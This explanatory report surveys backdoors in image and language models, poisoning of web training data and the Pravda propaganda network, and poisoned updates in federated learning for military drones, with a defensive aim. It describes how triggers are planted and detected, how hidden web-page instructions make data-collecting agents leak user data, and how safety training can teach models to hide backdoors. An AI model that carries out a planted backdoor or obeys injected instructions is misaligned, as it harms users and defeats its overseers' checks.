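### Why language models are harder

BAIT, also from the Purdue team, searches for the output that a backdoor forces, because a language model has too many possible inputs to search for the trigger directly. If a backdoor makes the model write a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence makes the rest very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a starting point and checks whether the model gives the continuation an unusually high probability.

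BAIT's perfect score in April 2024 was based on only 12 test models. The team's own tests on 125 language models are better evidence. In those, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. But in October 2024, with 136 test models, no detector in the competition reached 0.6. The detectors' cross-entropy was above 1.0, worse than the 0.69 they would have got by giving every model a 50% chance of containing a backdoor.

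One possible reason is that BAIT works only if there is a fixed sentence to find. According to *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), methods that scan a model before deployment focus mainly on fixed targets, such as one category or one word. A backdoor can instead change how a model behaves without making it produce the same words each time. Reese and colleagues studied one that made a language model condescending. The trigger can also be a topic instead of a phrase.

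Some newer work tries to detect or remove backdoors with less information. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes feeding each of the model's answers back as the next question, on the theory that the model will drift towards text it saw in training. The test requires neither the trigger nor a clean base model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) and *BackFlush* (2026) aim to remove triggers that nobody has identified.

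In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its answers will find. For some simple kinds of model, inspecting the weights does not reveal it either. The proof rules out a scanner that catches every backdoor, but it does not mean that ordinary attackers hide their work this well.

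### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model can also learn a shortcut by accident. Reese and colleagues describe a model that classifies buildings in aerial pictures. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases seldom do, so the model learns to associate pitches with schools. If an adversary builds a pitch on a base, the model may then classify the base as a school. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". Exploiting one is a form of engineered failure that requires no access to the training data or the weights.

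The researchers tested the idea by training a model on more than a million satellite pictures. Its error rate on military facilities differed significantly for pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock. The result is exploratory because they tried many time windows and reported the strongest. The hour may also reflect another factor, such as the region shown.

Natural trojans may help explain why scanners raise false alarms. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best scanners. In some rounds, these models had more adversarial training than other clean models. If that training caused the false alarms, a developer who hardens a drone's object detector against camouflage could make it look backdoored.

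Recovering a working trigger therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it. One clue is how reliably the trigger works. On traffic-sign classifiers, planted triggers worked almost every time, while the natural weaknesses that testers found were less reliable. Ex-Ray, another Purdue tool, checks whether the trigger's features are among the ordinary differences between the two classes. If the recovered patch makes a tank look like a truck by adding a truck's cab, the weakness is probably natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of other scanners by 2 to 41 percent, but an attacker could try to choose a trigger that passes as natural.

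For a military buyer, the origin of a weakness matters less than whether an enemy can use it. A weakness that an enemy can reliably exploit is a reason to reject the model, whether or not someone planted it. Accusing the supplier requires more evidence, such as records of who changed the training data.

### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away an expensive model is wasteful, so TrojAI's last year included rounds for repairing them. NIST scored each repair by its fidelity:

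fidelity = (fall in attack success rate ÷ original attack success rate) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair lowers the attack success rate from 95 to 19 percent and accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model the first factor counts as 1, so only a loss of accuracy lowers the score.

On image classifiers, a method from the research institute SRI achieved a fidelity of 0.97 according to the results table, or 0.94 according to the text. It compares the model's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures and corrects the difference. Triggers then worked 7 percent of the time. Deleting suspicious weights instead achieved a fidelity of 0.52. However, SRI's method leaves the backdoor in the weights and depends on suitable reference pictures. In a separate test, triggers worked 18 percent of the time with reference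 pictures from the same kind of scene and 29 percent with pictures from elsewhere.

Repairs to language models went badly. The best entry scored 0.52, and triggers still worked in 66 percent of attempts. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so an entry that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. Three of the seven leaderboard entries scored lower. The entry that suppressed triggers most cut their success rate to 41 percent, but it left the models scoring 25 percent on a multiple-choice knowledge test, no better than guessing.

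Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's programme manager, told AFCEA that distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, was "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". Other triggers may survive, and a developer who doesn't know what a trigger is cannot test whether it has gone. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, further safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models and sometimes taught the models to hide them better.

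A later contest, Anti-BAD, had better results. Its development phase ran from November 2025 to January 2026, and it gave entrants several backdoored models for each task. The organisers' method, which averages the weights of these models, scored 81.2 overall, compared with 87.5 for a model trained on clean data. The winning entry scored higher than the clean model. Averaging probably helps because it dilutes a backdoor that only some of the models share, but a buyer with only one model can't use this method.

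### What a unit can check by itself

Small models are quick to scan. One team's weight analysis took about 5 seconds for each PDF malware filter in TrojAI, and a laptop could probably do it about as fast. The same analysis took about 11 minutes for each of the varied object detectors on NIST's server. A unit without a connection would gain little by repeating the scan, because the weights do not change between the base and the field. It only needs to use a digital signature to confirm that its file is the one the base approved.

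The unit can still check how the model responds to each picture. One method from TrojAI runs the model once normally and five times with random parts of the model switched off. A trigger tends to hold the answer steady, so a picture whose score hardly changes is suspicious. If one run takes 20 milliseconds, the check takes 120 milliseconds, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 3 metres in that time. Blurring the picture takes less computation and can destroy a finely detailed trigger, but it also blurs distant vehicles. Neither method repairs the model. Most repairs need clean, labelled pictures and further training, which a unit in the field probably cannot provide.

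The main work therefore has to happen before deployment. Weight analysis needs reference models with the same architecture as the model being tested, some clean and some deliberately backdoored. Even a simple image classifier takes 5 to 10 hours to train on an Nvidia A100 processor, so training 100 of them on four A100s would take about 5 to 10 days. The developer should also run trigger inversion, test any trigger it recovers on images from the places where the drone will fly, and set the alarm threshold for the onboard checks.

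Because a scan can miss a backdoor, the crew could also carry a second detector built from a different supplier's weights. A patch that activates a backdoor in one would probably not affect the other, and a disagreement between them would be a reason to hold fire. The protection is weaker if both suppliers trained on the same public data, because the two models may have learned the same shortcuts or been poisoned by the same examples.

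## Poisoned web text and the language models that analysts use

Shared public data is an even bigger weakness in language models, because developers train them on much of the public web. An intelligence analyst might use a model to summarise reports, translate documents or answer questions about an unfamiliar town. Ordinary propaganda works only on people who see it. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) points out that poisoned text can mislead analysts who never see the original, because it reaches them through a model's answer or a search result.

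### How public text gets into an answer

Pretraining adjusts a language model until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well across a huge collection of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive that publishes a crawl of roughly 2 billion web pages each month. Nobody can read that much, so developers use software to extract each page's main text, discard pages that look like junk and delete duplicates.

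Developers then fine-tune the model, often on questions paired with good answers. A defence contractor might use military reports for this, but it might also buy examples from outside suppliers or have AI systems collect them.

Retrieval gives a language model additional text after training. The software divides a stored document collection into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and gives them to the model with the question. An attacker therefore needs only a few documents that rank highly for one question, however large the collection is. Suppose a collection holds a million articles, but only six passages mention a village, and five come from one propaganda network. If the model receives five of those six passages, at least four will be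 propaganda.

A unit that expects to lose its connection has to carry copies of the model and its document collection, including any false information they contained when they were copied. Suppose a website falsely reports on 1 May that a bridge has collapsed, the base copies its collection for the unit on 2 May, and the website withdraws the report on 3 May. A connected system can find the correction, but the unit's system will keep reporting the collapse until the next copy arrives. The unit's copy also excludes any false information published after 2 May.

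### Expired addresses and timed edits

Researchers studying poisoning used to assume that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider could get that access.

One method is to buy expired domains that image collections still list, the attack that the US agencies priced at $60. Carlini and colleagues found that this sum could often buy control of at least 0.01 percent of a collection for a year. They bought some expired domains, supplied no pictures and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulated attack run on their own computers, replacing 1,000 of the roughly 400 million pictures in a collection called LAION-400M made a model trained on it misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time.

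The other attack uses Wikipedia. Developers train models on copies of the encyclopaedia that its operators make on a regular schedule, and an outsider can predict roughly when the operators' software will copy each article. A false edit made just before then stays in the copy even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. Using past editing records, and without changing any articles, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have placed edits in 6.5 percent of English articles and up to 25 percent in some other languages. They expect that blocks on suspicious accounts would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

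Six of the image collections now publish a hash for each picture. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check works, but it can discard usable pictures. Of 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, although website owners often resize or re-encode pictures for harmless reasons. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended holding each copy back so that trusted editors could correct it before release. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 percent. The researchers also checked two collections for signs of the expired-domain attack and found none.

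### The 250-document experiment

Poisoned text changes a language model only if the training set contains enough of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as training sets grow. Researchers had usually expressed the amount as a poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the training data, which suggested that bigger training sets were safer. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. At the standard ratio of text to model size, the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

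Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make a model write gibberish when the phrase appeared. The researchers detected gibberish using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely each token in a text is. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

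Clean training text does almost nothing to counteract poisoned examples of a rare trigger phrase, because it contains no examples of what should follow that phrase. It does contain accurate accounts of a well-known battle, and these counteract a false claim about it, so the result does not mean that 250 false articles can change what a model writes about a war.

The experiment also did not show that such a backdoor would reach users, because Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survived the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate test, they trained a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behaviour. Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text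 into the training data, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

### Replications and limits in 2026

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the central finding for fine-tuning. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights, whether the model learned a backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. But clean examples taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent, so an attacker risked exposing the backdoor if poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

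Harmful behaviour is harder to implant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, then fine-tuned the models on clean data so that they could operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the model download and run an attacker's program. The table gives results for their largest model, which has 4 billion weights, after all the clean fine-tuning. The larger document counts are scaled up from the smallest.

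| Trigger | Poisoned share of pretraining text | Poisoned documents | Prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string of characters | 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| Rare string of characters | 0.1% | about 500,000 | 10.5% |
| Ordinary text from the user's own files | 0.1% | about 500,000 | 92.7% |

The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. In this study, they produced the harmful action on 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run. The 92.7 percent figure is less alarming because each prompt had 32 tries. If every try had the same chance of success, a rate of 8 percent per try would produce roughly that figure. But an agent that handles thousands of requests also gives the attack many chances to succeed. The attack was more effective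 on larger models, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

Biased opinions seem to fade more easily than backdoors. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added comments favouring one company over a rival to the pretraining text. With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, their largest model's answers favoured that company in 71.5 percent of test questions, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After both models were fine-tuned on clean conversations, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

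Graf and colleagues also estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in training data. About 3.4 percent of pages had comment sections, text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters:

chance of inclusion = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them, so the estimate does not account for the websites' spam defences.

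Some deliberately bad text has already entered collections used to train language models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use to delay data-collecting software or feed it errors. It found 564 such documents in Common Crawl and one in FineWeb, a widely used pretraining collection. One of the tools supplies computer code with deliberate mistakes. Two-thirds of its samples were faulty, but 93.6 percent passed a public quality filter that checks whether code looks right without testing whether it works. The same filter passed 95.0 percent of real code.

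### The Pravda network

A much larger source of doubtful text is Pravda, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites also known as Portal Kombat. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites only copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes heavy use of machine translation. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of human readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports, but that purpose is an inference.

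Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the network's false claims differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on these claims and found that they repeated them about a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked stories to four chatbots. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked websites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

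These results may not conflict. Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, notes that NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its method, while Alyukov and colleagues described theirs in detail. The chatbots they tested drew on pro-Kremlin sites more often when a subject had little coverage elsewhere, a gap that researchers call a data void. NewsGuard asked about stories the network had pushed, so its questions probably involved more data voids. Military analysts often ask about small places and recent events that few reliable outlets cover, so the higher figure may be closer to their experience.

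Neither study shows that the articles entered any model's training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented NewsGuard's finding as evidence that they had, but a chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article it was never trained on.

The best evidence on training comes from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of the web archive Common Crawl. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is only about 0.002 percent of a single monthly crawl, and developers filter the archive before they use it. To test what a model had learned, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the article almost word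 for word. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023.

DFRLab could not run this test for Pravda because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. Another Russian operation had nearly 10,000 pages in the Common Crawl archive, but the model reproduced none of the text DFRLab tried. Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, were archived without their text because Common Crawl does not run the scripts that load it. A page's presence in the archive is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned its text, and a model that can complete an article will not necessarily present its claims as true when answering a question.

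*The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, mixes these findings together. It describes material from Pravda, Glassbridge and RT together, then reports that a major model reproduced "this content" nearly verbatim. The article is right that analysts have reason to worry, but nobody has yet shown that Pravda's articles changed a model through training.

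### When AI agents collect the training data

Agents are language models that use websites and software to carry out tasks. Developers increasingly train them on recordings of other agents at work: a strong model performs thousands of tasks, and a smaller, cheaper model learns to imitate it. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can poison these recordings without editing the dataset directly, by hiding instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The strong model follows the instructions while collecting data, and the smaller model learns the harmful action along with the task.

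In one test, the researchers poisoned 200 of about 4,000 recordings in this way. They also tried supplying poisoned recordings directly and starting from a model that already had a backdoor. All three routes worked. A small number of poisoned examples made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80 percent of the time when the trigger appeared, while the agent still did its ordinary job well. Four safety filters, each commercial or publicly available, and one method that examines the model's weights either failed to stop the attack or raised too many false alarms to be practical.

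The tests used fairly small models in simulated shops and websites. An agent on an isolated military computer also couldn't send stolen information to an outside server, though it could delete or alter files, or store the information until the link returned. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, using a list of permitted commands and requiring human approval for risky ones. This check works whatever the trigger is, and a disconnected computer can still enforce the list.

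### Choosing sources and showing them

An allow-list, which admits text only from approved sources, would keep out Pravda and most other unknown websites. Blocking known bad domains is easier still. For *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 Pravda domains in 1,482 hours of processor time, or about a day on a 64-core server. But a blocklist catches only domains that somebody has identified, and approved sites can also carry bad text. Strangers post comments on them, their domains expire, and volunteers have cited Pravda pages on Wikipedia. A strict allow-list also leaves fewer documents about obscure places, which makes data voids worse.

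Analysts who study Russian propaganda need to read it, so the rules should differ between training and retrieval. Developers can leave propaganda out of the training text and keep it in the searchable collection with a warning label. Labels do little good in training. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents openly marked as false, and the models still absorbed the claims unless the claims were outrageous. The models easily recognised the warnings when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, so a label has a better chance of working in retrieval, where the software can instruct the model to take it into account.

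A dated snapshot, with a hash for each document, shows whether anyone has altered the collection since the base approved it, but not whether the documents were accurate to begin with. Its main advantage is that a base that later discovers a false source can tell units which documents to ignore, in a message short enough for a poor link. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing snapshots of the same page from different dates and treating newly added comments as suspicious. This would catch a sudden campaign but not text that had been there since the first snapshot.

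Deduplication, which removes repeated text, should work well against a network that republishes the same articles. But machine translation and light rewriting make copies harder to match, and deduplication had no effect on the comments that Graf and colleagues tested. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write poisoned documents in many styles on thousands of topics, which leaves few duplicates to find.

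Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting web content only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but Pravda already has about 150. The test should therefore count a claim's independent origins. Suppose five retrieved pages report that a bridge has collapsed. Three belong to Pravda, the fourth is a Wikipedia article that cites one of them, and the fifth is a local newspaper with its own photograph. The claim has two origins, and only the newspaper offers its own evidence. Software can group pages by owner and shared wording, but it may miss hidden connections. Requiring two independent origins would also hide some true reports, since the first account of an event often has only one.

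A citation for each claim lets the analyst make these judgements. It should open the stored passage and give its publisher and date, so the analyst can see when a confident summary rests on a single website. Without a connection, the analyst can check the claim only against other documents in the same collection, which may share the same gap. Citations also cover only retrieved text, because a model cannot reliably name the training documents behind something it learned in pretraining. If the software requires a source for such a claim, the model may cite a retrieved passage that only mentions the same place. The system should mark any statement that no stored passage supports, and the analyst should treat it as a lead to check.

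## Models that keep learning in the field: poisoned updates over broken links

Vehicles in a unit with a poor connection could train on their own camera footage and share the results whenever they can connect, rather than wait weeks for a retrained detector. Federated learning works this way, combining updates that separate devices compute without pooling their data. An update to a small detector is also far smaller than hours of video, which suits a weak link. But the base never receives the images behind an update, so it can't screen them for patches. An enemy who captures one vehicle also gains a way to change the model that all the others use.

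### How the base combines updates

At the start of a round, the base sends the current weights to the vehicles it can reach. Each vehicle trains on its own pictures for a while, then sends back an update, the difference between its new weights and the ones it received. The base averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model:

new weights = old weights + step size × (update 1 + update 2 + … + update *n*) ÷ *n*

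Many versions of this method, called federated averaging, give more weight to members that trained on more pictures, so a false member can gain influence by exaggerating how many it used.

An enemy who controls a vehicle can feed it altered pictures and let it train normally, or can skip the training and write the update directly, which gives more control. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single false member who knows the other updates can move the average to any value. (Computer scientists call a member "Byzantine" if it may send anything, through malice or a fault.) Suppose five honest vehicles report changes to one weight that add up to 5. An enemy who controls a sixth can make the average 5 by sending 25, because (5 + 25) ÷ 6 = 5.

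The enemy may need only a vehicle's credentials to submit updates in its place. Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026), in *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, ran federated learning on five Raspberry Pi computers standing in for drones and gave a sixth computer the credentials of one of them. The server refused the impostor while the real member was connected. Once the researchers forced that member offline, the server accepted the impostor within about a minute, raised no alarm and used its next two updates. The impostor sent ordinary updates, so the test did not measure damage. Better authentication would address this weakness, but it would not stop a genuine vehicle from learning from scenes the enemy had staged.

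### Seven vehicles and one weight

Suppose seven vehicles report how much to raise a single weight. Five are honest and report 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1. The enemy controls the other two, which report 10 each. The mean is 25 ÷ 7, or 3.57, more than three times what any honest vehicle reported. The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is 1.1. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Dropping two at each end leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, which average 1.07.

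The median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. It assumes that at most *f* of the *n* reporting members are false, gives every update a score and uses only the update with the lowest score:

score = sum of squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest other updates

With seven reports, two of them from attackers, Krum scores each report by adding up its squared distances from its three nearest neighbours. The report of 1.0 scores 3 × 0.1², or 0.03. A report of 10 matches the other 10, but its next two neighbours are honest reports of 1.1, so it scores 2 × 8.9², or about 158. Krum uses 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

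Krum's guarantee requires the number reporting to be at least twice the number of attackers plus three:

*n* ≥ 2*f* + 3

Krum's guarantee requires seven reports when there are two attackers, so losing one honest vehicle of the seven breaks it. The error bound in the proof divides by *n* − 2*f* − 2, which is 1 for seven reports and 0 for six. Krum can still work without the guarantee, and in this example it chooses an honest value from six reports. With five, it compares each update with only one neighbour, and it chooses a false report because the two false reports match each other exactly.

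| Reports that reach the base | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 10, 10 | 3.57 | 1.1 | 1.07 | 1.0 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 10, 10 | 4.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 10, 10 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 1.0, 10, 10 | 7.0 | 10 | – | – |

If only 1.0, 10 and 10 arrive, the median is 10 too. The trimmed mean has no values left to average, and Krum has no neighbours to count.

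*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) slightly adapts the Krum aggregation rule so that it compares each update with more neighbours. The adapted rule guarantees a limit on the error whenever attackers are fewer than half of those reporting. If the number of reports drops from seven to six, the largest possible error rises only from about 2.3 to 2.4 times the widest gap between honest updates.

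Krum also discards useful information, because it keeps only one member's update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the rules on CIFAR-10 photographs spread unevenly over 1,000 members. Accuracy was 86.6 percent with plain averaging, 46.9 percent with Krum and 86.2 percent with Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates. Practitioners often preferred Multi-Krum, although there was no proof that it was robust until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) provided one.

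All these rules can also exclude honest updates that a military user needs. If only one vehicle has filmed trucks in a new pattern, its update is the outlier, and the median and Krum will probably leave it out, although it contains what the other vehicles most need to learn.

### Rounds with too few vehicles

Losing honest vehicles lowers accuracy even when nobody sends a false update. Sabo and colleagues disconnected two to eight of ten Raspberry Pis during four of ten training rounds. Final accuracy fell from 57.0 to 49.8 percent when the devices had similar data, and from 55.4 to 39.6 percent when each had a different mix. On faster Nvidia Jetson boards with different mixes, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points.

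Broken links also make attackers more likely to form a majority of the vehicles that connect. If three of the seven vehicles connect at random, the chance that both false ones are among them is 5 in 35, or 14 percent. Over ten such rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is 79 percent. An enemy who can jam the honest vehicles can create such a majority deliberately.

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, tested the problem with 25 simulated members, five of them attackers. Each member had a 10 percent chance of taking part in a round, so on average two or three reported. Two standard training methods, each using a robust rule in place of the mean, collapsed during the first pass through the data, when attackers first outnumbered honest members. In an easier test with 50 percent taking part, the same methods collapsed by the fourth pass.

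The researchers solve this by having the base store each member's last report, reduce it slightly for each missed round and use it in place of the missing report. In the example, suppose 1.0, 10 and 10 arrive and the base still holds 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1 from earlier. Ignoring the small reductions, the median is 1.1 again. This method stayed stable and had the highest accuracy in most tests, although it did poorly with some of the robust rules. Otsuka and colleagues leave attacks designed specifically against the stored reports to future work.

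Each stored report is momentum, a running average of the member's recent updates, which helps against a patient attacker. A false vehicle that reports 1.1 every time, instead of 10, stays within the honest range but always pushes in the same direction. Averaging over several rounds reduces the random variation in honest updates, which makes a steady push easier to distinguish.

A base can also refuse to update the model when too few vehicles report. In *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, Maric and Abbas (2026) simulated 200 members, 15 percent of them attackers. When each member had a 2 percent chance of connecting, attackers made up roughly a third or more of the reporting members in over 21 percent of rounds. The danger to a median is lower, because attackers can't take it over until they make up half of the reporting members,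 which by the paper's formula happens in about 10 percent of rounds.

In another simulation with a 3 percent chance of connecting, skipping every round with fewer than eight reports removed the sudden errors but slowed learning. Saving reports until eight had accumulated restored most of the speed. But the saved reports start from different versions of the model, and the oldest may no longer fit the current one.

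### Why a late update looks like a false one

A base's server can wait for updates from every vehicle it has selected, or apply each update as it arrives. An enemy can exploit either choice by jamming. In *FLINT*'s experiments (2026), jamming one member held up the whole group when the server waited. When it didn't wait, training continued, but the model's errors increased and the damage could outlast the jamming.

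Suppose a weight in the shared model is 2.0 and its best value is 3.0. A vehicle copies the model, loses its link for a week and correctly calculates that the weight should rise by 1.0. By the time it reconnects, the other vehicles have raised the weight to 2.9 and are sending updates of about 0.1. The late update is ten times as large as theirs, as a poisoned update might also be, and adding it in full would take the weight to 3.9.

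Discarding a late update also has a drawback, because the vehicle that was cut off longest may have been closest to the enemy. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) warns that ignoring slow members can harm accuracy, while malicious members can delay their updates on purpose and pass as slow ones. A compromise is to give an update less weight as it ages, but a false vehicle with a good link then has more influence than an honest one in a jammed area.

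The median and Krum need several updates to compare, so they don't work when a base applies updates one at a time. In *SecureAFL*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare each member with its own past instead:

ratio = change in the member's update ÷ change in the shared model between the two versions it trained on

A vehicle that has been away long may send a very different update, but the shared model has also changed a lot, so the ratio can stay normal. The base rejects an update if its ratio is above the 80th percentile of past ratios. It then estimates what the absent members would have sent and takes the median of these estimates and the new update, if accepted.

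The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 50 simulated members, 20 percent of them attackers. Kardam is an older defence. Zeno++ requires the base to hold trusted data that resembles the members' own.

| Test | No defence | Kardam | Zeno++ | SecureAFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, no attack | 22% | 25% | 23% | 23% |
| Error rate, random noise sent as updates | 80% | 45% | 33% | 30% |
| Error rate, attack adapted to the defence | 86% | 87% | 32% | 35% |
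| Backdoor success rate, enlarged updates | 100% | 42% | 54% | 3% |

SecureAFL did best overall, though Zeno++ was slightly better against the adapted attack. On a simpler set of clothing pictures, SecureAFL also had the lowest error rate when 40 percent of participants were attackers, and it stayed stable when updates were up to 50 rounds late. Kardam's error rate rose steeply with long delays because it could not reliably distinguish late updates from malicious ones.

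The simulation chose members and delays at random, which makes for easier conditions than a battlefield, where jamming can cut off the same vehicles together for days. The estimates for those vehicles would then rest on old information. Even in the simulation, the typical estimate late in training was off by about 60 percent of the true update's size.

In a swarm with no base, each drone has fewer updates to compare, because it receives them only from its current neighbours. Huang and Yang (2026) argue in *TASER* that this makes most tests for outliers impractical, and that constantly changing links prevent drones from building up reputations. Their method breaks each update into frequencies, much as image compression does with a picture, and keeps only those that matter most for the main task. They report that backdoors then worked less than 20 percent of the time and accuracy fell by less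 than 5 percent.

### How many members can an enemy control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on federated learning assumes far too many attackers. For a phone keyboard with a billion users, controlling 25 percent of members would take 250 million phones. With more realistic numbers, they found that plain averaging held up fairly well. On CIFAR-10, poisoned data from 0.1 percent of members lowered accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 percent, and updates written directly by attackers, who made up 0.01 percent of members, lowered it to 82.9 percent. With robust aggregation rules, attackers making up 1 percent of members lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. The tests covered attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors.

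The argument does not apply to a small group of vehicles, because one captured vehicle in a group of seven is 14 percent of the group and two are 29 percent. Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider directly written updates a minor risk in small groups such as banks or hospitals, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Contracts and professional maintenance do not protect a drone that has crashed on the enemy's side of the front.

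One of their simple defences, capping the size of each update, may still help. With a cap of 2, the two reports of 10 count as 2 each, and the mean of all seven reports falls from 3.57 to 1.29. If only 1.0, 10 and 10 arrive, the capped mean is 1.67, while the median is 10. The attackers can still shift the average a little in every round, and a cap that is too low would also shrink a large honest update about a new kind of camouflage.

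### One device learning from its own stream

A vehicle with no partners can train in stages on its own recordings, a method called continual learning. It has no other reports to check those recordings against, and a whole stage may come from one place that the enemy controls. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) measures how much harm one poisoned stage can do.

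Their attacker can alter the pictures in a single stage but has no access to the model or knowledge of the other stages. The labels stay correct. The simpler attack blurs every picture in the stage. A "bait" attack blurs only half of the classes, which encourages the model to recognise them by the blur instead of by what they show. The researchers divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into a first stage of 50 classes and five later stages of 10. They poisoned the fourth stage, and the model kept no pictures from earlier stages.

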